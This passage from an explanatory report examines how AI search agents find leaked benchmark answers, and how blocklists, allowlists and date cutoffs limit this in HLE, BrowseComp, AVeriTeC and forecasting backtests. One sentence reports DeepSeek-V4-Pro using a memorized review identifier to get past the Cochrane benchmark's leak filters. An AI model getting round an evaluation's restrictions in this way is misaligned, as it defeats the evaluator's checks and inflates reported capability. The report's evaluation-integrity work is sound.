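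This kind of protection also goes out of date quickly. One entry on the list is a Chinese news page whose address contains the date 28 February 2026, more than a year after HLE's release. Anthropic had published its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, with its own HLE blocklist, three weeks earlier, and even a list that was complete that day would have missed the page. Another entry is a post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, so the material now spreads through agents' writing as well as people's.

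### How far the corrections moved the scores

The corrections to the Opus 4.6 card give some idea of how much leaks affect scores when an evaluator already has safeguards. The two BrowseComp corrections each lowered the score by about a quarter of a point. Anthropic's improved detection also flagged three more leaked answers on HLE with tools, which lowered that score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

These changes are small, but on HLE and in the single-agent BrowseComp test they come only from flagged answers that Anthropic's first check had missed. With no check at all, leaks would probably have raised the scores more. In the single-agent test, Anthropic also rechecked only the best-scoring configuration, so the other results on the same chart may still include leaked answers.

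The change can be larger for other agents. One that Pang and colleagues tested on BrowseComp lost more than five points after they blocked known leaks.

Anthropic marks every confirmed case wrong for Fable 5.1, which errs on the strict side. If the three HLE answers resembled the 11 leaked BrowseComp answers from the team of agents, eight of which were still correct in a rerun, then fewer than one of the three would be lost in a rerun on average. That would lower the score by about 0.03 points, while marking all three wrong lowers it by 0.12. Undetected leaks raise the score. Nobody outside Anthropic can say which effect is larger, but with numbers like these neither would matter much unless two models were nearly tied.

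The corrections are a good reason to keep transcripts. Anthropic published the HLE correction within two weeks of the card's first revision, and the BrowseComp corrections a few weeks later. An evaluator who had kept only the final answers would have had to rerun the whole test to find the leaks.

### Allowlists and the Valyu result

With an allowlist, the agent can read only sites the evaluator has approved. For the Carrow Point question, the evaluator might approve a few archives of lighthouse records, including the ones with the survey and the log. Birch could still do the research needed to answer the question, and the evaluator wouldn't have to find every copy of the dataset.

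Valyu Deep Research, a commercial search agent, gives an idea of how well this can work. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* tested it on the first 100 questions from MedQA. The researchers compared each question with the pages the agent had visited, then checked by hand whether a page contained both the question and its answer. They found no leaks, while Gemini Deep Research had leaks on 60 of the same questions.

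The researchers suspect that Valyu searches restricted or curated sources, such as PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and seldom visits general web pages. If so, its search works much like an allowlist that leaves out exam-preparation sites. They offer a similar explanation for the 9% leak rate of Step Deep Research, whose search engine is geared towards Chinese pages and may find fewer English copies of the test. Both explanations are guesses about companies' private systems. Testing the same agent with an open search engine and then with an approved list of sources would give much better evidence.

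Valyu's result of zero leaks is also uncertain, because a tool with a true leak rate of 3% would show none in a sample of 100 questions about 5% of the time. For commercial agents, the researchers could see only the addresses of visited pages and the agents' summaries and answers, so they would have missed an answer that appeared in a search snippet.

Valyu scored 87% on these questions, compared with 99% for Gemini and 93% for Step. Valyu may have missed some answers because it had a narrower set of sources, but its underlying model could just as well be weaker. The researchers have no score for Valyu without search, which would help separate the two explanations.

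Valyu's leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a benchmark of yes/no/maybe research questions taken from papers in PubMed. These same sources seem to have protected Valyu on MedQA.

Whether this counts as contamination is debatable. In its usual form, PubMedQA gives the model the abstract of the relevant paper and tests whether it can interpret the results, so an agent that finds the abstract has found text the benchmark would normally supply. The paper also predates the benchmark, so it falls outside Han and colleagues' definition, which covers only material derived from the test. A score from such a run could still be a fair measure of how well the agent finds and reads research papers, but it would be a poor measure of whether the agent could work out the answer from other evidence.

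An allowlist therefore has to suit the benchmark. Before approving a site, the evaluator needs to know where the questions came from and whether finding the original source is part of the task. An index of research papers seems fairly safe for MedQA, but it contains the source of every PubMedQA question.

The larger drawback of allowlists is that they limit what the test can measure. BrowseComp questions can involve a football match, a university or an obscure film, and part of the difficulty is working out where to look. A short list of approved sites would partly reveal where to look and might leave out the page with the answer. Allowlists work much better for specialised subjects with a few well-known sources than for the open web.

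### Comparing scores under different restrictions

Two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable if the agents were tested with different blocklists. Suppose two developers have equally good models, but one blocks only Hugging Face and the other uses a list as long as Anthropic's. If the pages that only the longer list blocks would add one point to the first model's score, that model will come out a point ahead. The same can happen between two models from one company if its list grows between tests. A longer list can also lower a score unfairly by removing sources that the agent needed.

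The cleanest remedy is to rerun the older model with the new list, but this is expensive and may be impossible once a company has withdrawn the model. Otherwise, a dated copy of the list at least lets readers see that the conditions differed.

Anthropic has become more open about this. The table of contents of its Opus 4.5 card, from November 2025, lists no appendix with an HLE blocklist, but the Opus 4.6 card included one three months later. Anthropic may have used a blocklist earlier without publishing it. Disclosure varies even within a single card. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes the HLE restrictions in detail but mentions neither a blocklist nor a transcript review for DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks from Perplexity. DRACO asks for long reports and grades them against detailed criteria, so an agent can't pass by copying one short answer. Leaked criteria would presumably still help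 it.

DeepSeek's table of HLE results gives no such details. Publishing full logs would let readers check far more, but would also put answers where later agents can find them. An evaluator could avoid that trade-off by giving the logs only to reviewers who agree not to repost them.

Commercial search agents are the hardest to check from outside. According to *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, they typically return a written summary and a list of references, without the searches or intermediate evidence. An outside evaluator can check those references for copies of the test, but a page may have changed since the agent read it. The researchers want companies to release the search queries, the URLs retrieved and the intermediate evidence. An evaluator could then do the kind of review that Anthropic does on its own models.

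## How a dated search cutoff is set and what it blocks

A blocklist hides only pages that someone has already found. A search cutoff filters pages by date, so it can also hide copies of the test that nobody has reported. In the lighthouse example, it would prevent Birch from finding the copied dataset but not the much older survey and log.

### Choosing the date

| Type of test | Usual cutoff | What it should hide | What it should leave |
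|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Day before the benchmark's publication | Copies of the test, discussions of it, logs of earlier runs | The facts behind the questions |
| Backtest | Day the question opened | The outcome and the news leading up to it | What a forecaster could have read that day |
| Fact-checking | Day of the claim | Fact-checks of the claim and later reporting | Evidence available when someone made the claim |
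| Predicting a scientific result | Day before the paper appeared | The paper, its press coverage and later papers citing it | Earlier research and data |

For a scientific result, the relevant date is the paper's first public appearance, often as a preprint posted months before the journal version. In *BioStudyBench*, agents are asked to reproduce the findings of new biomedical papers from public data. Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) traced each candidate paper to its earliest version and excluded 95 because a preprint had appeared too early.

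A one-day difference in the cutoff can matter too. If an answer went online on the morning of 1 March, a filter that admits pages dated 1 March will let it through. *PACE* (2026), which tests AI systems on mathematical research problems, treats a cutoff date as midnight at the start of that day in universal time, so the whole day is excluded.

Backtests vary more in which date they use as the cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) uses the day the question opened. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, uses the day the forecast was due, which can be later. This is fairer when comparing an agent with people who forecast on that day, because with an earlier cutoff the agent would lack news that they had. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) accepts articles up to two days before the question closes. Scores under these rules aren't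 comparable, because an election is easier to forecast with news from up to two days before it than with only the news available when the question opened.

### AVeriTeC and the date of the claim

In fact-checking, the search cutoff is the date of the claim. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) presents a dataset of 4,568 real claims that 50 organisations had fact-checked. For each claim, annotators wrote questions and answered them with evidence from the web. They could use documents linked from the published fact-check, but not the fact-check itself. If those weren't enough, they could search Google, limited to pages from before the claim.

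The rule has some gaps. When annotators couldn't find the date of a claim, they used the date of the fact-check, which may have been several days later. The search bar relied on Google's estimates of when pages appeared. If a claim had circulated earlier, another organisation's fact-check can also predate the cutoff. Schlichtkrull and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the answers in their development set came from fact-checking sites, mostly for this reason. They describe their guarantee against later evidence as approximate.

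The organisers of a competition built on the dataset supplied a store of documents for each claim. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) reports that some of these stores contained human-written fact-checks of the same claim, so the organisers had to release a corrected version.

### Both cutoffs must come before the answer

A search cutoff does nothing about what the model read in training. By its dates, a test is clean only if both of these hold:

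- the model's knowledge cutoff comes before the answer became public;
- the search cutoff comes before the answer became public.

HLE was released in January 2025, so an evaluator can set the search cutoff at 31 December 2024 to hide every copy posted since. But a search cutoff can't remove copies from a model's training data. Li and colleagues collected developers' knowledge cutoff dates for eight models, and all eight dates fall after HLE's release. Claude Opus 5.5 has the latest, June 2026, so its training data may include about 17 months of pages posted after the release, including copies of the questions. The other seven cutoffs fall between September 2025 and May 2026, so the dates can't rule out leakage through training data for any of the eight models.

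The search cutoff is still worth setting. If it works, anything the agent gains over its closed-book score comes from pages older than the benchmark. The cutoff does not correct the closed-book score, which could be inflated if the model's training data included the benchmark.

Developers often give only the month of a knowledge cutoff, which can leave it unclear whether a test came out before or after the cutoff. Murphy lists January 2025 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same month HLE came out. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, took Gemini 3 Pro's January 2025 cutoff to mean the end of that month and tested only on medical reviews published later. This is a sensible precaution, although stated cutoffs are not fully reliable.

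*ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether agents can find the papers that inspired a later paper. Its agents search a collection that excludes anything published after that later paper, and the main agents' models have knowledge cutoffs that predate every paper used as a test case.

Other tests are certain to meet only the search condition. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) requires all evidence to predate the claim, but only 22 of its test claims are newer than the January 2025 cutoff of Gemini 2.5 Pro. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which has agents propose research ideas, limits retrieval to papers from before 2026 and acknowledges that this doesn't control what the models remember. Its researchers tested each of five models on 10 later papers and found no reliable recall, but the sample is so small that a model that remembered one paper in twenty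 would pass about 60% of the time.

In a backtest, the answer becomes public when the question resolves. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the example of whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. The model has to forecast the outcome if the question resolves after its knowledge cutoff, but may recall it if the question resolves before then.

A model whose training data ends before a question resolves may still have an unfair advantage. Suppose a question opens on 1 March and resolves on 1 June, and the model's training data runs to 1 May. The model can't have read the outcome, but it may know two months of news that a forecaster on 1 March did not have. A strict backtest would therefore require the knowledge cutoff to come before the forecast date. Murphy's backtest meets this requirement, since the forecasts are for 26 October and 9 November 2025 and the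 latest stated cutoff among the main models is August 2025.

### How the filter works

The simplest method is the search engine's own date filter. Adding "before:2025-03-01" to a Google query is meant to limit results to pages older than that date, and DuckDuckGo lets users set a date range. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* found that both often let later information through. Search services for developers usually take the date as a setting in each request. The evaluator's software should fill in that setting, because an agent that writes its own requests could leave it out.

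The engine compares the cutoff with the date it has stored for each page. That date may come from the page's metadata, information in its code that readers don't normally see, or it may be an estimate. Because it can be wrong, careful evaluators add a second check on whatever the engine returns. Murphy combined four measures:

1. The Brave search engine received the cutoff through its "freshness" setting.
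2. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the results and removed any whose text contained information from after the cutoff. This was meant to catch pages with an old date and newer content.
3. Tools for fetching data stopped at the cutoff. A request for share prices returned only earlier prices, and a request for a Wikipedia article returned an earlier version.
4. The software blocked any web address given in the question or its rules for deciding the outcome, since that page might now show the result.

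The second check also removes many clean results. Murphy had another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, audit the results for one set of questions. According to Grok's verdicts, which no person checked, Gemini removed 320 of the 341 results with later information, but also 577 of the 1,931 without it. One of the pages it wrongly removed described typical weather in Dijon and happened to mention June 2025. Grok also judged that about 1.5% of the results the agent saw still contained later information.

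Dates in database records sometimes need checking too. Li and colleagues found that the databases they searched could date a 2026 paper 1 January 2026 when its record lacked a month and day. A paper from August 2026 would then pass a filter set to June. Their tools therefore apply the cutoff in the query and check every returned date again.

An evaluator can avoid much of this trouble by limiting the agent's searches to sources that date their pages reliably. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) suggests Wikipedia and news outlets with clear dates. The agent then cannot search the rest of the web, including forums, company pages and most personal sites.

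### Pages without a date

Many web pages have no clear publication date, and the evaluator has to decide whether the agent may read them. Excluding these pages reduces the risk of a leak but can remove a great deal of legitimate evidence. Perplexity told Han and colleagues that its filter relies on metadata and may not remove pages that lack it.

In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) tried to find out when each page used as evidence for AVeriTeC's clearly true or false claims had appeared. The table shows the best clue they found to the date of each of 5,565 pieces of evidence.

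| Best available clue | Share |
|---|---|
| Date in the web address, such as /2020/10/30/ | 9.6% |
| Publication date in the page's metadata | 28.8% |
| Some other date in the page's code | 1.7% |
| Only the date of an archived copy | 40.5% |
| None | 19.4% |

An archived copy proves that a page existed before a claim only if the copy itself was made before the claim. AVeriTeC's archived copies date from when the evidence was collected, usually after the claim, so most of these dates were of little use. Lu and Setiawan dropped pages with a late archive date or no date at all.

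Of the pages with a usable publication date, 18.8% were newer than the claim, despite AVeriTeC's rule. Some of these pages may have been linked from the fact-checks, so they didn't have to come through the date-limited search bar.

Lu and Setiawan then had the language model Qwen3-14B judge 2,513 claims, first with only evidence they could date to the day of the claim or earlier, and then with evidence of any date.

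| Claims | Early evidence only | Evidence of any date | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some early evidence (1,152) | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 |
| No early evidence found (1,361) | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 |
| All | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 |

The filter left more than half of the claims with no evidence, and those claims account for most of the overall difference. It probably removed some evidence for them that was old enough but undated. Lu and Setiawan treat 3.1 points as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, but that limit is convincing only for the claims that kept some early evidence. For the others, some of the restored pages may have been written after the claim, so part of the 9-point gain could also be hindsight.

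In tests on QuanTemp++, a set of claims about numbers, the date limit made practically no difference because there was little later material to remove. About 91% of the evidence the model received without the limit would have passed the filter anyway.

### The date-cutoff test on HLE, SimpleQA and GPQA

The agents that Han and colleagues tested lost accuracy on HLE and SimpleQA, but hardly any on GPQA, when the search cutoff was set just before each benchmark's release. Sonar Deep Research's loss on HLE was particularly noticeable. The agents still did much better on HLE and SimpleQA than they did without search, so plenty of useful material predated the benchmarks.

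The drop on HLE and SimpleQA is not necessarily the amount by which leaks had inflated the scores. Han and colleagues say only that newer pages contributed to accuracy and perhaps to contamination. They chose the cutoff on the assumption that nobody should need newer information to answer the questions. Even if that is true, newer pages can make the answers easier to find. A review article from March 2025, for example, might explain an old chemical result more clearly than the original paper. An agent that finds the review has not cheated, but the cutoff hides it along with the copied datasets.

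A filter may also hide a page that predates the benchmark if its owner has since edited it and the search service stores the date of the latest edit. Undated copies of the test have the opposite effect if they get past the filter, because the drop in score will then understate the contribution of leaks.

Adding an earlier cutoff would help separate the effect of blocking leaks from the effect of losing ordinary pages. Han and colleagues ran their tests about five months after HLE's release, so a cutoff just before release removes about five months of pages. Suppose an agent scores 30% without a cutoff, 24% with that cutoff, and 22% with one five months earlier. The pages from those earlier five months contain no copies of HLE, so the 2-point drop comes only from losing ordinary pages. If the five months after release held about as much useful ordinary material, leaks would account for roughly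 4 points of the initial 6-point drop. This estimate is rough, since recent pages may be more useful or rank higher in search results, but it is better than attributing the whole drop to leaks.

### Changing only the date

In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) define a date-controlled tool as an ordinary tool with an adjustable latest date, such as a search engine that returns only pages up to 2015. Their main variable is the search date, which the evaluator changes while keeping the agent and the task the same.

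In one study, researchers removed half or three quarters of the words at random from the abstracts of papers reporting scientific breakthroughs, and agents had to fill them in. The agents could use Google with a cutoff date three years before the paper's publication, at publication, or three years after it. A program then scored how close the completed abstract was in meaning to the original.

The agents' results varied with the search date, but less for more capable models, with GPT-4o affected less than GPT-3.5-turbo. Xian and colleagues attribute this to better reasoning, which they say can make up for poor search results. Memorization is another possible explanation. The papers they plot date from 2003 to 2021, and famous abstracts from those years are very likely to be in the training data. A model that has memorized an abstract can complete it without searching, whatever the date setting.

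They also let agents choose among search tools that each covered a single year. Without further guidance, the agents tended to pick the latest one. Instructions to reason step by step led GPT-4-turbo to try other years. On papers from 2015 with half the words missing, these instructions raised its similarity score from 0.78 to 0.86 but lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's from 0.79 to 0.61. An agent in a backtest has a reason to prefer the newest pages, so the evaluator, not the agent, should set the date.

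### Cutoffs combined with blocked sources

Since a page's date may be missing or wrong, some recent benchmarks also block the documents most likely to contain the answer. Jung and colleagues built one from Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on a medical question and end with a short conclusion. The agent must reach that conclusion from other sources. The search tools drop results that are newer than the review, come from the Cochrane review database, have "Cochrane" in the title, or match the title of one of the reviews. The browsing tool withholds page text that contains "Cochrane" or the target review's title.

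People checked 150 of the tool outputs and found that the filters had caught about 97% of the leaks. The leaks that got through were indirect, such as news coverage of a review. However, a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got past the filters by using a review identifier it had memorized to fetch the article from another database. Jung and colleagues have since closed that gap.

With the restrictions on, the F1 scores of all eight systems in the main test fell, by between 0.020 and 0.172. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the agent's statements the review supports with how much of the review's conclusion the agent covers. OpenAI's o3-deep-research fell from 0.508 to 0.337.

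Jung and colleagues conclude that much of the performance with unrestricted tools came from finding the reviews themselves. That is plausible for o3-deep-research, but GPT-5.1's results show that the restrictions did more than remove leaks. GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 with no tools, 0.344 with unrestricted tools and 0.300 with restricted ones. Removing leaked reviews could explain why the small gain from searching disappeared, but not why the score fell below the one with no tools. The filters also hide older Cochrane reviews that a human researcher could properly consult, and the remaining sources may have misled the agent.

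The 25 tasks in Li and colleagues' *BioStudyBench* come from papers first published between July and September 2026, after the stated knowledge cutoffs of all eight models. The literature tools apply a date limit, block the target paper by its identifiers and web addresses, and remove links to later papers that cite it. General web search is off, and the agent can download data only from approved sites. None of the 8,071 records the tools returned had a date after the cutoff.

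Each model also did the tasks without tools or data, with pass rates of 24% to 51%, compared with 56% to 95% with full access. The models could therefore reach a quarter to a half of the findings without tools or data, even though, by the stated dates, they could not have read them.

A larger test by Li and colleagues suggests why. They gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions from 2,131 new papers. When a paper had found an effect and the model reported not knowing the finding, it still predicted the direction and statistical significance correctly 81% of the time. But across all the papers, it also predicted a significant effect for 61% of those that reported no effect. Much of its success probably came from knowing what such studies usually find, which neither cutoff is meant to prevent.

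## Why date filters on live search engines let later information through

A search cutoff works only if the search engine has a record of what each page contained on the cutoff date. Suppose the Carrow Point lighthouse survey went online in 2009, and in April 2025 a visitor posted the answer, 153,202, in the comments. The engine still dates the page 2009, so a cutoff of 28 February 2025 lets it through, and Birch reads the answer. Backtests are especially vulnerable because people add an event's outcome to many web pages after it happens.

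### The forecasting bot that brought the problem to notice

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. It used GPT-4o to write search queries, read the articles they returned, weigh the reasons for and against an event, and estimate its probability. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) claimed that the bot did better than experienced forecasters and about as well as crowds of them. Their evidence was a backtest on 177 events from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one. The bot's accuracy was 87.7% and the crowd's was 87.0%, a difference of about one event.

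The comparison was fair only if the bot had no more information than the crowd. Phan and colleagues assumed that GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023 and relied on the search engine's date cutoff to keep out later articles.

One of their test questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with a cutoff of 1 October 2023. Google dated the top article 11 August 2022, but its text included updates from 19 April 2024. This was the first search Habryka tried, as described in a comment on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the forum's copy of the announcement.

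The bot's code also checked the publication date in each page's metadata, but for this article that date was August 2022 as well. Habryka later found that the code looked for the date of a page's last update too, and added a correction, while doubting that such dates are reliable. According to FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, the check for updates depended on Google's faulty dating and on a script that looks for dates by pattern matching. (FutureSearch builds forecasting systems itself and declared a conflict of interest.)

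Phan and colleagues also used a filter to discard articles that obviously contained later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that some articles will get past such a filter, and that even a successful removal can make the bot look better at forecasting than it is. Suppose an article from March predicted that a bill would fail, and in June the publisher added that it had passed. A forecaster in March might have believed the prediction, but the filter removes the whole article, so the bot never sees the misleading evidence.

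### The Brier score and the rerun

Danny Halawi, the lead author of an earlier paper on AI forecasting, ran the bot's code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023, and compared it with the crowd using the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an election win that happens, 30% to a strike that doesn't, and 60% to a merger that doesn't. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, which average about 0.16. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Confident mistakes are penalized heavily, so a forecast of 95% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.90 on that question.

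Brier scores are comparable only when they come from the same questions. If every event in a set has a 5% chance of happening, a forecaster who always answers 5% can expect a score of 0.0475. If every event has a 50% chance, an equally well-informed forecaster can expect a worse score, 0.25.

On Halawi's questions the bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, so the bot closed only about half the gap between constant 50% forecasts and the crowd. This is good evidence against the claim that the bot matched the crowd, but it doesn't show that leaked search results produced the original score. Halawi used the same search code, so updated articles could have helped the bot in the rerun too. The first problem Halawi raised was that GPT-4o's training data seemed to extend past October 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) reports that the model also appeared to have information about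 an earthquake that November.

Metaculus invited the team to enter the bot in its live tournament, where the questions have not yet resolved, so no web page can contain the outcome. Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* likewise uses forecasts from the company's tournament instead of a backtest.

Forecasting systems have improved greatly since then. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes developers who say their systems are beating prediction markets and the stock market. Luck could explain some of those profits, but leaked search results could not, since the events had not happened when the systems placed their bets. Backtests remain harder to trust. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, does not treat them as conclusive evidence that any bot matches the best human forecasters, partly because many of the studies report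 leaks.

### An audit of Google and DuckDuckGo

Habryka's search showed that a date filter could fail, but not how often. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* measured this with 393 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2021 and 2025. The researchers did the following:

1. They had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each question.
2. They ran the queries with the cutoff set to the day the question opened, using Google's "before:" operator and DuckDuckGo's date range. They collected about 100 different pages per question from Google and slightly fewer from DuckDuckGo.
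3. They downloaded the text of each page. For very long pages, they kept only the passages most relevant to the question.
4. They gave each page to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, along with the question and its outcome. The model scored the page from 0 to 4 for how much its later information gave away.

DuckDuckGo returned usable results for 389 of the questions. In total, the researchers collected 38,879 pages from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo. The table shows the scoring scale, with examples adapted from the researchers' instructions to the model. The examples use an imaginary question about whether countries X and Y will both ratify a treaty by 2024, with a cutoff of January 2021. The last two columns give the share of real questions with at least one page at that score or higher.

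| Score | Later information on the page | Example | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, or nothing relevant | A 2024 copyright notice | – | – |
| 1 | On the topic but no help | The treaty's secretariat renamed a working group in 2024 | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 | A weak hint | X joined a related initiative in 2023 | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 | Strong evidence, or the answer to part of the question | X's parliament took up a ratification bill in 2023 | 71.0% | 81.2% |
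| 4 | The answer | The official register shows that Y is not eligible to ratify | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About a third of all the pages contained something from after the cutoff (33.2% for Google and 34.5% for DuckDuckGo), although much of it was harmless.

Two people labelled 134 pages to check the model's scores. When scores of 0 and 1 were merged, the model's score matched theirs on 76.1% of pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. For pages that revealed the answer, the model's F1 score, which penalises both missed leaks and false alarms, was 0.82. The researchers had used the labelled pages while refining the model's instructions, so agreement on new pages may be somewhat lower.

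The question-level figures are very sensitive to false alarms, because one page out of a hundred is enough to count a question as leaked. If the model wrongly gave a 4 to one page in 200, about 39% of questions with no real leak would count as revealing the answer. A sample of 134 pages is too small to rule out an error rate that low. Trimming the long pages may have lowered the figures by discarding passages that contained leaks.

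These figures also don't give the chance that a particular agent sees the answer, because few agents read 100 pages. If three pages out of 100 reveal the answer and an agent opens ten at random, it has about a 27% chance of opening at least one of the three. However, agents don't choose at random, and a page that reports the outcome is likely to look promising.

### How later information gets past the filter

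Often the engine has the right publication date, but the page has changed since then. One question in the audit, with a cutoff of 11 November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The search returned a database of missile tests, first published in 2017, whose maintainers had kept adding launches through 2023. Pages like this are a particular problem because a forecaster would want to consult them, and they need regular updates to stay useful.

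Backtests of trading strategies have the same problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* mentions that Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer hold the original figures. A strategy tested on Enron's 1999 earnings may therefore use figures that no investor had in 1999.

A page can also show new material around an unchanged article. For the same missile question, the search returned a 2016 article whose main text contained no later information, but a "related articles" section included a snippet about a launch in December 2023, which revealed the answer. Comments and adverts can leak information in the same way. Extracting only the main text would prevent many of these leaks, but wouldn't help with the missile database, where the later information is in the main text.

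Some pages have the wrong date. One search, with a cutoff in November 2021, was for a question about whether another country would join NATO before 2024. It returned a page marked as last updated in 2020, but its text mentioned Finland joining in 2023. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives a similar example, in which a search limited to January–September 2024 looked for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation of atomic-bomb survivors. It returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced in October. Checking the page's own date again doesn't catch these errors, because that date is wrong.

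A page can also reveal an outcome by leaving something out. One question, opened in October 2021, was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025 that listed no war, so a model could reasonably conclude that the answer was no. The researchers never scored an omission above 3, because a list may be incomplete.

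Omissions are hard to filter because no sentence on the page states the outcome. A crude check would have caught this page because its web address contains "2025/06", but most of the other examples require reading the text. In Murphy's backtest, a second model did this and removed most of the leaking results, but also many clean ones.

### Why older cutoffs leak more

The share of pages with later information was much higher for questions that opened earlier. The audit included no questions from 2024.

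| Year of cutoff | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 46.3% | 47.1% |
| 2022 | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| 2023 | 34.5% | 31.4% |
| 2025 | 26.6% | 27.7% |

The researchers' explanation is that pages returned for an older cutoff have had more time to be updated. More events also count as later information when the cutoff is older. On the same unchanged page, a mention of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a leak for a question from 2021 but not for one from 2023. The mix of topics may also have differed from year to year, which the researchers did not adjust for.

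More than half of the pages in the audit came from 2025 questions, so the overall rate of about a third underestimates leakage in a backtest on questions from 2021 or 2022. Using recent questions reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, since more than a quarter of their pages still contained later information.

### What leaked pages do to a forecast

The researchers then tested how much the leaks helped a forecaster. They had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes/no questions that opened in 2025, after its knowledge cutoff, and for which Google had returned at least one page that revealed the answer. The model forecast each question several times, with a different selection of the retrieved pages each time.

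| Pages the model received | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Only pages with no later information | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

The clean pages barely changed the model's mean score, which was about what it would have got by answering 50% every time. When the model was given strongly leaking pages, fewer than five per question, its mean error fell by more than half. The median error of 0.014 means that on at least half of the questions, the model gave a probability of about 88% or more to the outcome that occurred.

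This result makes the audit's count of leaks more believable. The forecasting model didn't know the outcomes, so many of the pages with a score of 4 must have pointed clearly to the answer. The evidence would be stronger if a different model had made the forecasts, because gpt-oss-120b could misread a page the same way when scoring it and when forecasting from it. It also knew the outcomes when it scored the pages, so it may have selected some that pointed to the right answer only by luck.

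The researchers suggest that the model did worse when given only the pages that scored 4 because it lacked supporting evidence from the other pages. But the medians are identical, and two confident mistakes among the 93 questions would be enough to produce the whole difference in the means.

The researchers chose these questions because each had a page that revealed the answer, so the drop from 0.242 to 0.108 is not the average inflation in a backtest. They also didn't test the model on everything the search returned, with a few leaking pages among dozens of clean ones. The model might overlook the leaks in such a mixture, or recognise them immediately.

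As a rough estimate, if 41% of questions leak the answer, and the Brier score improves by 0.134 on those questions and doesn't change on the others, the average score improves by about 0.055. The true improvement could be smaller if the model overlooks leaks in a full set of results, or larger because pages with a score of 3 would help on other questions. Even half that improvement would matter, because the AI system in Halawi's earlier paper scored only 0.03 worse than the human crowd (0.179 versus 0.149), as FutureSearch notes.

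### Leaks through the ranking of old pages

Even if every page were correctly dated and unchanged, a live search engine could still leak later information through how it ranks them. A search limited to 2019 uses today's ranking system, which draws on links, clicks and associations between words that developed after 2019. Articles about something that later became important may therefore rank higher than they would have in 2019.

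Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI and statistics, described this problem in another comment on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, during the dispute over FiveThirtyNine. Branwen argued that if Israel had attacked Iran, older articles predicting an attack would have risen in the search rankings, and those predicting the opposite would have sunk or disappeared. A model that read the top results would then predict an attack, even though none of those articles reported one. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, another commenter suggested how this could happen. If Israel invaded Lebanon, later news stories would link to earlier articles speculating about an invasion, and those links would push the earlier articles up the rankings.

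Branwen also suspected that Google was dropping genuine old articles from its index, which would leave wrongly dated pages as a larger share of the results. For example, if a search matches 1,000 genuine old pages and 50 wrongly dated ones, about 5% of the results are wrongly dated. If the engine drops 900 of the genuine pages, that share rises to a third.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* looked for signs of this in real searches:

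- A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 prominently returned pages about US politics, although the date became famous only with the attack on the US Capitol in 2021.
- A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally known during the COVID-19 pandemic.
- A search for "October 7" limited to before 2022 returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, while a search for "June 18" with the same limit returned largely neutral results, with no mention of the Battle of Waterloo.
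- A search for "Yamal" limited to the first half of 2022 returned, among its top five results, a fan forum's discussion of Lamine Yamal, then a 14-year-old footballer.

The first result for "jan 6" was a page with the wrong date, which shows directly that the filter failed. The second was an article about how the Electoral College works, and the influence of later events on its ranking can only be inferred. The researchers acknowledge that they can only hypothesise about such cases, because they can't see how Google would have ranked the same pages at the time.

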